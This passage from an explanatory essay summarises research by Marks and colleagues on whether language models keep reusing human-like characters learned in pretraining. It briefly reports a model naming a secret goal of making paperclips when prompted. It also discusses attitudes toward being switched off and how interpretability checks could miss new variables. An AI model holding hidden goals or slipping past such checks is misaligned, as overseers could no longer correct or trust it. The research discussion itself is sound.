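The explanation relies on regularities in people. For example, someone who lies about money is more likely to lie about other things. As developers use more synthetic text and more task rewards, those regularities account for less of what a network learns. Marks and colleagues don't estimate how much training text now comes from AI systems, so we can only reason about the direction of the effect, which depends on the kind of text.

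Tracking anybody's character does little to help a network predict machine-written maths solutions and code. In the invented example, suppose three-quarters of the training text is of this kind and the network represents every trait worth at least 1/20. Each trait is now worth a quarter as much on average, so the number represented falls from 20 to 5, and the leading trait's share rises from 28% to 44%. The space of characters becomes more compact, but only because character is less useful for predicting the text. A network with a minimum of 1/80 would represent all 20 traits again, so growth in size could cancel the effect.

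Training on stories and conversations written by models could also reduce the number of dimensions. Costa and Vicente cite Xiao and colleagues, who found limited diversity among the people that language models simulate. If misers in model-written text are more alike than real ones, a network trained on that text can predict a miser's behaviour with fewer variables. Those variables may fit real people less well.

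Text about AI systems introduces characters that don't closely resemble any human. When researchers wrote the start of a line of reasoning about Claude Opus 4's secret goal and had the model continue it, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think post-training is extremely unlikely to have taught it this answer. They also list traits that developers might want but that rarely appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off and cooperating with many copies of oneself. Human text contains little evidence about which other traits should go with these. A network might link comfort with being switched off to wisdom or to despair, and which link it learns could depend on a fairly small number of documents.

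Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect that networks will keep reusing characters from pretraining. Adapting an existing character is easy, especially since nearly all post-training for assistants consists of conversations and rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Post-training may also teach models little that is new. They cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but note as counterevidence that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles by Donoway and colleagues seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Finally, text about earlier chatbots keeps entering the pretraining data, so each generation of models may start with a more detailed AI assistant character, which post-training can build on even if it resembles no human.

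Marks and colleagues are less sure that this will last if post-training grows massively, and they think characters might also become less useful for tasks such as interpreting genomic data or running hundreds of factories directly. They also warn that the evidence for reuse may be biased, because researchers may find variables inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones. If so, a study of a future model could find all the familiar directions for honesty and malice still working, but miss new variables that had taken over some of their functions. They consider it plausible that the persona account will remain as useful as it has been, but also that it will become much less useful.
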